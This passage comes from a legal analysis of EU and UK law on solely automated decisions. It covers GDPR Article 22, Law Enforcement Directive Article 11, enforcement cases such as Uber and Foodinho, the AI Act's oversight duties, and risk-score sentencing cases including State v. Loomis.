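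| Automation | Based solely on automated processing, including profiling | Same |
| Effect | Legal effects, or similarly significant ones | An *adverse* legal effect, or a significant effect |
| Contract or consent as an exception | Yes | No |
| Authorisation by law | Yes, with suitable safeguards | Yes, with appropriate safeguards |
| Minimum safeguards in the text | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, a right to contest | Human intervention |
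| Sensitive data | Explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, plus safeguards | Suitable safeguards |
| Discriminatory profiling | No separate ban in the article | Banned if it discriminates on the basis of sensitive data |
| Right to information about the logic | Yes, under Article 15 | No equivalent |

Article 11 is stricter in one respect because it lacks those exceptions. Only a law can authorise an automated decision, so a prosecutor cannot rely on a suspect's consent. Its safeguards are weaker, because the text guarantees only human intervention. Recital 38 of the directive adds the chance to express a view, obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, but a defendant will want a basis for these protections in the national statute or the rules of criminal procedure.

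The word "adverse" excludes some decisions that help the person concerned. If software alone granted a prisoner early release, the decision would have no adverse legal effect. The release might still count as a significant effect, since that part of the article does not mention harm. A refusal would fall under the article on either ground.

SCHUFA probably applies to Article 11 as well, because the key words are the same. One of its supporting arguments is weaker there, because the judges relied partly on the right to information about the logic of an automated decision, and the directive contains no such right. A supplier of risk scores could therefore argue that there is no comparable gap to close. The better answer is that the risk of evading the prohibition is just as great in criminal justice, and the consequences are worse.

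### The human check on passenger data

The Court gave its most detailed account of human review in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, June 2022), a case about air passenger data. Under another EU directive, airlines send booking data to a national police unit. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and with criteria set in advance, such as travel patterns associated with drug smuggling. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the national law that implemented the system.

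The directive already required a person to review each positive match individually, and it prohibited the authorities from taking a harmful decision based only on the automated processing. The judges had figures showing that, in 2018 and 2019, individual review had found at least five out of six people flagged by the software to be false positives.

They then required member states to give the reviewing officers clear and precise rules, including objective criteria for checking whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The officers must also check that the automated processing does not discriminate. The unit must document its work so that others can verify whether it was lawful. When the police or another authority decides what to do about the passenger, it must, where appropriate, prefer the result of the human review to the machine's.

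The Court also barred the units from using self-learning systems that change the criteria or their weighting without human intervention, because the directive requires criteria set in advance. The judges worried that nobody might be able to work out why such a system had flagged a passenger. The reviewer then could not assess the match properly, and the passenger might have no effective way to challenge it in court.

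The judgment goes further than WP251 because it covers the instructions and records that reviewers need, and not only their authority and competence. It interprets the passenger data directive in the light of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, so it does not directly bind a court that uses a risk assessment tool. Its reasoning would still be hard to dismiss in a criminal case, where an error can put someone in prison for years.

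In the passenger review, officers examine only the people the software flags, so they can remove false positives but will not find a dangerous passenger it missed. A sentencing judge sees every defendant, and so could in principle correct scores that are too low as well as those that are too high.

### The United Kingdom's definition

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the ...". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act uses the same test for the police and other law enforcement bodies.

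Under the definition, a token human step is insufficient, a point that still depends on guidance and interpretation in the EU. But the Act does not specify what makes involvement meaningful, and it does not mention the reviewer's authority, training, time or access to information. Ministers may make regulations stating that particular kinds of decision do or do not have meaningful human involvement, so a future government could tighten or loosen the test without a new Act.

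The Act also relaxed the restrictions on solely automated decisions, so the strict limits now apply mainly to significant decisions that use sensitive data. Most other significant automated decisions are lawful if the controller informs the person affected, lets them comment on and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Law enforcement bodies can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

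### How the Digital Omnibus would change Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed two changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The first would replace the right at the start of the article with a statement that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects may be based solely on automated processing only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. The second would widen the contract exception so that it applies even if a person could have taken the decision.

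The first change might make little difference, since "only where" still prohibits everything outside the exceptions. But critics could reasonably worry that a court would interpret a permission with conditions more generously than a right with exceptions. The second change would have a clearer practical effect. The Working Party's guidelines treat automation as unnecessary for a contract if there is an effective, less intrusive way to reach the same goal, which may include a human decision. Under the proposal, a lender would no longer have to explain why its staff could not assess loan applications.

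According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states' early draft appeared to drop the new structure. A recital in the June compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) again described Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But it kept the idea about contracts, stating that a controller may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could also take it.

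The Council's presidency did not present this as a major reform. Its note of 11 June, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026), contains a long list of GDPR simplifications that does not mention Article 22. Putting the point in a recital would leave the text of Article 22 unchanged, but could still change how courts read the word "necessary". A lender could therefore gain much of what the Commission had offered it.

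Ambassadors considered a later compromise on 7 October without adopting it, and agreed a revised text on 21 October. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the Council circulated this text as document 14756/26. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, written for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, White reported changes on sensitive data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but none to Article 22. Because the text was revised further between June and October, a company that hopes to rely on the June wording about contracts should check recital 38 of the October document.

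The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and negotiations with the Council cannot begin until it does. Rijo counted more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament. Stroebele Romero reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) that the political camps were still far apart in early October. Cornelißen, citing the German news site netzpolitik.org, writes in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Ireland's presidency of the Council will have ended by then, so another member state would lead the talks.

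The package could later affect criminal justice too. In the June draft, the Council of the EU stated that the necessary adaptations of the Law Enforcement Directive should follow once the GDPR amendments were adopted. The clarification about contracts would have no obvious place in Article 11, which has no contract exception. A change to the basic prohibition would matter much more to defendants and would require a separate legislative proposal.

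## What courts and regulators have enforced

Courts and regulators have issued a small number of rulings on solely automated decisions, nearly all about work, credit and welfare. Ride-hailing firms, food-delivery platforms and a credit agency are among those that have lost. None of the main cases concerns a criminal sentence. The rulings still matter to a defendant because Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive uses the same key words as Article 22 of the GDPR, and because the rulings show what an authority looks for when an organisation says that a person made the decision.

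### The Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber after it accused them of fraud and closed their accounts. They sued in Amsterdam because Uber runs its European business from the Netherlands. A British drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps platform workers obtain their data, supported the claims.

The drivers won the first judgment by default on 24 February 2021. The district court declared that Uber had based its decisions to end their contracts and deactivate their accounts solely on automated processing. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University law blog, reproduce the passage. Because Uber had not appeared, the court had no evidence of human review to assess.

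On 11 March the same court reached the opposite result in a parallel case against Uber. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud, which specialists in a risk team in Kraków then investigated, and that at least two of them had to agree before the company permanently closed an account. The court accepted this. It also held that the automatic blocks Uber imposed during investigations, which no employee had ordered, were temporary and so did not affect drivers seriously enough to fall under Article 22.

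The Amsterdam court of appeal overturned the finding on permanent deactivation in April 2023 because Uber had failed to show what the Kraków team contributed. Uber produced no evidence of the employees' qualifications or knowledge, nobody had spoken to the drivers before the decision, and the messages informing them of it were in standard terms. The court concluded that the human involvement was not much more than symbolic.

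The lower court had treated the rule that two specialists must agree as a strong safeguard, but the appeal court gave it little weight because there was no evidence of how the specialists had applied it to these drivers.

The drivers' remedy was mainly information. The appeal court ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions, but Uber did not do so to the district court's satisfaction. In October 2023, the district court ordered Uber to pay the drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The penalties were for withholding the explanation and did not compensate the drivers for losing the work.

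Drivers brought a simpler case against Ola, an Indian competitor of Uber that then operated in Britain. Ola's software deducted money from their earnings when it classed a trip as invalid. On the day it accepted Uber's account of the Kraków team, the district court found that no person was involved in Ola's deductions. It held that the deductions were solely automated decisions and ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria behind them.

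### The €825 million fine on Uber

A separate complaint from France led to the largest penalty so far under Article 22. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, but PersonalData.IO, the Swiss association that helped the drivers retrieve their data, dates it to 2019 in *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026). The case went to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, because the GDPR gives the lead to the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment.

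The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct from 2018 to 2022, in a decision dated 17 August 2026, which it announced four days later. Uber's software suspended drivers when it flagged suspected fraud, such as taking an unnecessary detour or accepting a trip without meaning to complete it. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and deactivated them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority found no human intervention in these decisions.

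The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber, but the share of the fine imposed for automated decisions is not public. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, dated 8 October 2026, cites both Article 22 and the duty in Article 13 to inform people when collecting their data, but gives only a single total. The authority had not yet published the full decision when the compliance vendor Kaamel wrote *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026). Although the authority emphasized Article 22 most in its public statements, it would be wrong to describe the whole sum as an Article 22 fine.

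The amount also reflects Uber's size. Regulators may fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, and Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of turnover, a little under half the maximum.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Its defence differs by type of deactivation, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It also says that few drivers were affected, and that it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one ground, and excludes drivers the software temporarily suspended on suspicion of fraud.

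Uber says the temporary suspensions were usually brief. It won on a similar point before the Amsterdam district court in 2021, and this may be its better argument. The regulator answers that a suspended driver immediately stops earning through the platform. A court could accept that and still ask how long a suspension must last before it significantly affects someone, since an hour without work is very different from a fortnight.

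Uber also points out that its policies include human reviews and a way to dispute a suspension, but a review that comes only after a driver complains does not change how the company made the original decision.

Another possible defence is the exception for decisions necessary to perform a contract. Kaamel notes that the authority did not say in its announcement whether Uber relied on it. Even if the exception applied, Uber would have had to offer human intervention and a real chance to contest the result, which would have been difficult if drivers did not know what they had supposedly done wrong. A spokesman for the authority told the news service MLex that Uber had not explained its reasons well enough for drivers to understand and challenge the decisions (Newman, 2026, *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*).

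The two Uber disputes raise different problems. The drivers who sued in Amsterdam had permanently lost their accounts for alleged fraud, and Uber could point to people who had reviewed their cases. The regulator's findings on suspected fraud cover only temporary suspensions, in which it found no human involvement. The fine is therefore much larger than anything the court of appeal imposed, but the appeal judgment is the better precedent on nominal human review.

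The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A platform covered by those laws can no longer defend an automated suspension as necessary for the contract.

### Credit decisions in Austria and Hamburg

In Austria, a man applied online for electricity from Unsere Wasserkraft, a supplier owned by the province of Styria. The company emailed to welcome him as a customer, then emailed again about a minute later to reject him for inadequate creditworthiness. It had used a score from KSV1870, an Austrian credit agency.

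In August 2024, the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a man whose application had been rejected. According to heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent*, noyb argued that the speed of the rejection alone proved that it was automated, because no employee could have dealt with the application in that time. The Austrian data protection authority looked beyond the timing. It reconstructed the process step by step and found no human involvement in the rejection, according to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen.

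In September 2025 the authority held that both companies had taken automated decisions. KSV1870 had no contract with the applicant, no statute authorised its decision, and he had not given explicit consent. The authority therefore prohibited the agency from calculating and passing on his score for automated decisions unless he consents. However, it accepted that the supplier's automated check was necessary for entering into a contract. It reprimanded both companies for a lack of transparency, and noyb (2025) reports that they must give the applicant a comprehensible explanation.

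It is a little odd that the supplier could lawfully let software reject customers using a score the agency could not lawfully provide, but this follows from the SCHUFA ruling, under which a credit agency needs its own exception. The prohibition protects only one man, so KSV1870 did not have to stop scoring everyone else. But the same reasoning would apply to any applicant in his position, which gives the agency a strong reason to change its practice.

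Whether the contract exception should have been accepted is questionable. An energy supplier may well need to know whether a new customer will pay, but it is not clear that it needs to determine this without an employee reviewing the refusals. Under the EU data protection authorities' own guidelines, one consideration is whether a less intrusive method would work.

On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain its automated rejections of credit card applications. When customers asked for reasons, the company replied with boilerplate. The fine was not for the automation itself. Because no human took part in the decisions, the authority did not have to judge the quality of any human review.

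Courts have reached similar results in other recent credit cases. The Austrian Federal Administrative Court ruled on 28 May 2025 that a credit agency had given too little information about the logic of its automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025). In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before it visited customers' homes. Complainants can often prove an inadequate explanation more easily than an empty review, because they already have the explanation in a letter.

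### The Italian delivery riders

In 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish platform Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho's software gave delivery riders a score that determined how early they could book shifts, so riders with low scores had to take what others had left. The Garante found that the company had not told riders enough about how this worked or given them a way to obtain human intervention, put their side and contest decisions, including decisions that shut them out of work. Weeks later the Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million, partly because its system for assigning orders and shifts lacked transparency.

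The Garante examined Foodinho again after a rider died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in 2022. The platform then sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account, which any employee who knew of the accident would have stopped. In November 2024 the Garante fined the company €5 million for violations involving more than 35,000 riders, including its automated handling of scores, orders and deactivations. It also ordered Foodinho to change its practices and banned it from processing riders' biometric data.

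These rulings are less informative about nominal review than the Amsterdam appeal, because the Garante was chiefly concerned with what riders could do after the software had acted. The fines also covered matters such as location tracking and security, so they don't show how large a fine for breaching Article 22 alone would be.

### Scoring Austrian jobseekers

The Austrian public employment service, the AMS, had a stronger case than the companies that humans were involved in its decisions. Its software estimated each jobseeker's chances from data such as age, sex, education and previous employment. People with at least a 66% chance of three months' work within seven months went into the top group. Those with less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years went into the bottom group, and everyone else went into the middle. The AMS planned to concentrate its more expensive support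 on the middle group.

The data protection authority opened the inquiry itself, without a complaint from a jobseeker. In August 2020, before the planned national launch, it prohibited the system from the start of 2021. It held that the AMS lacked a sufficient legal basis for this profiling. The AMS replied that its counsellors made the final decision. They could move a jobseeker to another group, and internal guidelines told them to treat the score as one source of information. The authority doubted that guidelines would stop counsellors from routinely adopting the scores.

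In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS, finding that the decision was not solely automated because a counsellor made the final decision. The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside in December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA. It held that the score could itself be the decision if counsellors drew strongly on it, even though they had the formal power to decide. The lower court had to examine how counsellors would use the score.

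That court issued a further judgment under the same docket number on 1 September 2025. The Bavarian State Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) lists it among recent rulings on Article 22(1). This judgment is the starting point for citing the dispute. The court's 2020 ruling is no longer reliable, although some older commentary still treats it as good law.

The AMS case is probably the closest to sentencing, because a public official meets the person, has a file containing more than the score, and can depart from the recommendation. The authority intervened before the national launch, so nobody could yet count how often counsellors across the country followed the software, and both sides had to argue about what counsellors were likely to do.

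### Facts that count as evidence

The two courts that accepted a claim of human involvement in these disputes were lower courts, and higher courts set aside both rulings. The Amsterdam district court relied on Uber's description of its procedure, and the Austrian court relied on the counsellors' formal role. The higher courts asked what happened in practice. A claim of human involvement may still succeed, because the Austrian supreme court left open whether the counsellors' role was real, and an organisation with good evidence may never face a published decision.

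The facts below did most of the work.

| Fact | Where it mattered | How much it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Very little time passed | The Austrian electricity customer, rejected about a minute after his welcome email | A great deal if nobody could have read the file. A long delay proves little, since the case may just have waited in a queue |
| The software carried out the outcome itself | Uber's suspensions, Ola's deductions, the electricity rejection | Close to decisive, unless someone assessed the case beforehand |
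| Nothing showed that the reviewers were competent | Uber's Kraków team | Enough to undermine a claimed review. Evidence of training and experience could answer it |
| Nobody heard from the person | Uber's Kraków team | It suggests that reviewers had only the company's own data, though some cases need no conversation |
| The notice used standard wording | Uber's Kraków team | Weak alone, because a careful reviewer may also use a template |
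| Instructions told staff to think for themselves | The Austrian jobseekers | They show what the employer wanted, not what staff did. Having no instructions at all would be worse |
| Outcomes closely followed the score | SCHUFA, and the question the Austrian supreme court sent back | Strong evidence of influence, but a good tool and a good reviewer will also often agree |

A reviewer's lack of authority to overrule the machine is prominent in guidance but did not decide any of these cases. In a March 2025 consultation draft, the Dutch regulator said that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land. Uber's team in Kraków apparently had such authority, but Uber lost because it could not show that the team had used its judgement.

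Missing records hurt the organisation's case more than the complainant's. The GDPR requires the organisation, as data controller, to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation's basic principles, and in practice only the organisation can document what its reviewers did. A driver in Lisbon cannot prove what two employees in Kraków failed to consider. The court of appeal expected Uber to supply that evidence, so the gaps in it counted against Uber.

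People who won on these facts seldom recovered what they had lost. Most remedies were explanations, fines payable to the state, or orders about future processing. Large fines may also be overturned. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

### Police, prisons and criminal courts

There appears to be no published fine or order against a police force, prison service or criminal court for breaching Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive. Authorities have acted against the police on other grounds. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor for unlawfully using Clearview AI, a facial recognition service. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that laws in Hesse and Hamburg violated the German constitution by giving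 the police too much freedom to analyse data automatically. Neither case was about whether an officer or a computer had made a decision about someone.

Enforcement against courts is rare largely because data protection authorities are barred from supervising them. The Austrian authority could reconstruct how an energy company rejected a customer, but it could not do the same for a criminal sentence. A defendant can appeal, but an appeal court will usually ask whether the sentence is lawful and proportionate, and it may uphold a defensible sentence without finding out how much the score influenced it. In many countries, nobody can ask the judges either, because their deliberations are secret.

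The directive lets member states extend the same immunity to other independent judicial authorities, such as prosecutors, when they act in a judicial capacity. The immunity does not cover the police or an ordinary prison service, so the lack of enforcement against them must have other causes.

One obstacle to enforcement is that people rarely find out that police software has flagged them. Uber's drivers knew as soon as they could not log in, and the electricity customer had two contradictory emails. Someone whom police software has marked as dangerous may notice only that officers stop him often. The directive allows states to restrict access to data to protect an investigation. The person can then ask the data protection authority to check on his behalf, but it may tell him only that it has carried out the necessary checks. Even a person with full access has no right under the directive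 to information about the logic of an automated decision. Claimants won several of the credit and platform work cases through that right.

Another reason is that a police officer, prosecutor or prison governor nearly always signs the decision. A complainant must then prove that the official's review was only nominal, which is much harder than proving that nobody was involved. Among the cases described here, only the drivers' appeal in Amsterdam clearly succeeded on that basis, and it was easier to win because Uber produced so little evidence.

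Regulators' powers also vary. The GDPR sets EU-wide maximum fines, while the directive requires effective powers and dissuasive penalties but leaves the details to national law. Where a statute authorises the automated decision, the dispute is about the quality of the law rather than the official's conduct.

The lack of enforcement is poor evidence that police and prisons comply. A first case would be easiest to bring against a prison or probation service, because a regulator can inspect it and it may hold thousands of files that record both a score and the decision that followed.

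## What the law requires of a judge who sentences with an algorithm's help

No country appears to let a machine pass a criminal sentence. In 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge", but only for small contract disputes, and the Estonian justice ministry later denied the report. The closest thing to an automated punishment is the speeding fine that a computer issues from camera evidence.

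The European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar arrangement in *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), where officials had fined a driver without going to court. The judges held that a state may let officials punish minor offences if the person can then take the case to a proper court. A fine set by a computer would probably be acceptable on the same condition. But Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a prison sentence only after conviction by "a competent court".

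Some legal systems forbid judges to base a sentence on an algorithmic tool. Others, including Wisconsin, allow judges to use one if they can justify the sentence without it. Wisconsin also requires written warnings about the tool's limits.

### The right to a tribunal

Article 6 of the Convention entitles anyone facing a criminal charge to a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. The Strasbourg court does not seem to have ruled on sentencing software, but in a 2020 case about judicial appointments in Iceland, it held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, with technical competence and moral integrity. Software seems unlikely to meet that description.

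A human judge who simply follows the software is a harder case. The most useful precedent for a defendant may be *Chevrol v. France* (2003). A doctor with an Algerian degree wanted to practise in France under a treaty. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, asked the foreign minister whether Algeria was applying the treaty, was told it was not, and rejected her claim without examining her evidence to the contrary. The European Court of Human Rights held that she had not had a hearing before a tribunal with full power to decide her case. A judge who treated a risk score as binding would make the same mistake. But a judge who calls the score one of several considerations would not, and few judges would describe their use of a score differently.

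A defendant who cannot test a sentencing algorithm's score because the supplier keeps its workings secret could cite *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Turkish courts convicted a teacher of belonging to a terrorist organisation, mainly because intelligence data listed him as a user of an encrypted messaging app. The trial was unfair partly because he had no real opportunity to challenge that data. The case was about guilt, but Article 6 also covers sentencing.

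### The French ban

France still has the stricter rule for courts that its parliament adopted in 1977. The rule now appears twice in the 1978 act, in Articles 47 and 95. Article 47 is in the part that accompanies the GDPR, and some commentary, such as activeMind.legal's *Automated decision-making under French data protection law*, still uses its old number, Article 10. Article 95 is in Title III, which covers criminal justice data. *Law Enforcement Directive Implementation Country Report* (FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec, 2026) identifies it as the French version of Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive. A defendant appealing against a sentence should therefore cite Article 95, although Article 47 is better known.

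Both articles prohibit courts from using automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of a person's personality as the basis for a decision that involves assessing that person's behaviour.

The words "basis" and "personality" leave room for argument. A judge who gives several other reasons and then mentions a score can say that the score was not a basis for the sentence. Besides personality, the 1977 text covered processing that defined a person's "profile", but the present wording does not. A supplier could argue that software which counts convictions and notes the defendant's age evaluates a criminal record rather than a personality. That argument would fail for a tool that scores attitudes, friendships and use of leisure time, as some American tools do.

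French judges have had little reason to test these limits. AI Justice Atlas' *France* (2026), an Oxford University survey, found no reports of courts using AI to predict or make decisions. In April 2025 the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, listed uses for AI in searching, analysing and drafting documents, but said it had identified no need for AI to help decide cases. The Conseil d'État's charter of December 2025 bars AI from assessing facts, applying the law to a case or proposing an outcome, but it binds only the administrative courts, which do not pass criminal sentences.

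In 2020, the justice ministry launched DataJust, an attempt to build something close to a decision tool. The project was meant to extract figures from appeal judgments on bodily injury and perhaps produce an indicative scale of compensation for judges. The Conseil d'État upheld the decree behind it, but the ministry abandoned the project in 2022 because the work was too complex.

### What the AI Act adds

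The AI Act regulates the software and the bodies that use it. Its Annex III lists as high-risk AI systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. A separate entry covers tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend. A risk assessment tool used in sentencing would normally fall under one of these entries. Software for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, would not fall under either. A scoring sheet that a probation officer adds up by hand is probably not an AI system, so the Act would not apply even if judges gave the score great weight.

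Recital 61 of the EU AI Act sets out the general principle that AI may support judges in deciding cases but should not replace them, and that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". But no article of the act directly forbids a judge from adopting whatever the system proposes.

The detailed duty is in Article 14, on human oversight. The supplier must design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can:

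- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it.

Article 26 requires the body using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties make a real review possible, but a judge can still agree with the tool every time without giving a reason. Article 86 also gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role in it. This right may help a defendant more than Article 14 does, since a defendant can seldom inspect how a supplier designed its software.

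Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, but it is unlikely to stop most sentencing tools. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk systems, includes tools that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" on the basis of profiling, which means lawmakers expected some of them to be lawful. A tool that relied only on a defendant's age, address and family background would risk being banned, but one built mainly around proven convictions would more likely be classed as high-risk.

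The Article 5 ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The Council gave final approval to the amendments on 29 June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports, and the new date for systems listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027. Until then, a judge in the EU who uses a risk score is subject to the Article 5 ban, the national law implementing the directive, and ordinary criminal procedure, but not yet to Articles 14 and 26. The act as adopted in 2024 allowed systems already in use by public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

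Supervising courtroom AI may be delicate. According to EUbusiness, national authorities remain responsible for AI used by judicial authorities. AI Justice Atlas reports that the supervisors in France are the Conseil d'État, the Cour de cassation and the Cour des comptes, which audits public spending. This protects judicial independence but leaves the judiciary to check its own tools.

### State v. Loomis

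The leading judgment on risk scores in sentencing is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped three other charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them.

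Before sentencing, the judge received a report on Loomis that included results from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Its bar charts rate the risk of misconduct before trial, of any reoffending and of violent reoffending, each on a scale of one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

The report included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history, his record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". Loomis received two consecutive sentences totaling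 six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that using COMPAS violated his right to due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways.

Loomis could not check whether his COMPAS score was accurate, because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. The justices replied that he could check the information used to produce the score. The report listed 21 questions with his answers, including that he had been arrested 12 times, and he was free to argue that other evidence contradicted the result. But a defendant can confirm every answer and still not know whether the tool gives too much weight to one of them. A defence expert had testified that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

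Loomis also argued that using a score based on group data denied him an individualised sentence. The justices agreed that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not individuals. The state's corrections department had explained that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would score medium or high for risk of violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. The department expected its staff to disagree with such tools in about 10% of cases. But the justices thought that a judge who weighed the score alongside all the other information would know more about the defendant and could therefore individualise the sentence better.

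Loomis's last complaint was that COMPAS took his sex into account. The justices held that this made the tool more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not proved the judge relied on his sex. He had not brought a separate equal protection claim, which might have been harder to answer.

### The limits and the warnings

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to use COMPAS risk scores at sentencing, within limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge may consider it when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, setting the conditions of supervision, and assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, though it may not be the determining factor in that last assessment. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

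The justices required every report that includes a COMPAS score to list these limits and to warn the judge that:

- the supplier has kept the weighting of factors and the calculation of scores secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and not particular individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and it needs constant monitoring;
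- its makers developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The permitted and forbidden uses of the score are hard to separate. A judge may use it to help decide whether a man can be supervised safely in the community, but may not let it determine whether he is imprisoned. Yet a judge who finds that he cannot be supervised safely will usually send him to prison, which is roughly what happened to Loomis.

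Loomis lost the appeal. The sentencing judge had seen the corrections department's caution about COMPAS, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court had not yet required the new warnings. At a later hearing, the judge said that COMPAS had only supported a conclusion he had already reached, and that without it "the sentence would have been exactly the same". The court accepted this explanation. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

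The outcome was defensible on its facts, since Loomis had a long record and his own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. It is more troubling as a precedent, because the main evidence of the score's influence came from the judge whose sentence Loomis was challenging, and people do not always know what influenced them.

A 2017 case note in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that the warnings would do little to make judges sceptical, because they do not indicate how serious the criticisms are and most judges cannot evaluate the tool. Judges are also under pressure to use these assessments, and several states require it. By 2016, judges in Kentucky had to consider the results of a risk assessment in the report before them, and judges in Washington had to consider one if it was available. Experiments would be needed to show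 whether a warning changes sentences, but its legal effect is small if a sentence can stand without the warning.

Two justices who agreed with the result saw some of these problems. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that a judge may *consider* COMPAS but may not *rely* on it, and complained that the majority had used the words interchangeably. The words have different meanings, but it would be hard to tell whether a judge had considered the tool or relied on it. Justice Abrahamson proposed a rule that would be easier to check, requiring judges to evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record whenever they considered it. She also noted that the court had refused to let Northpointe submit a brief, then repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

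### Indiana and Virginia

Six years earlier the Indiana Supreme Court, in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), had been more enthusiastic. Malenchik pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. The judge sentenced him to six years, with two suspended, and mentioned his high scores on two questionnaires, the LSI-R, which estimates the risk of reoffending, and the SASSI, which screens for substance dependence.

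The justices upheld the sentence because the judge had independent grounds for it, including Malenchik's criminal history and his being on probation at the time of the offence. They held that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance and may not set the length of a sentence. A score may help a judge decide how the offender serves the sentence, for example whether to suspend part of it or order treatment. The LSI-R's manual supported this restriction, warning that the tool was "never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty".

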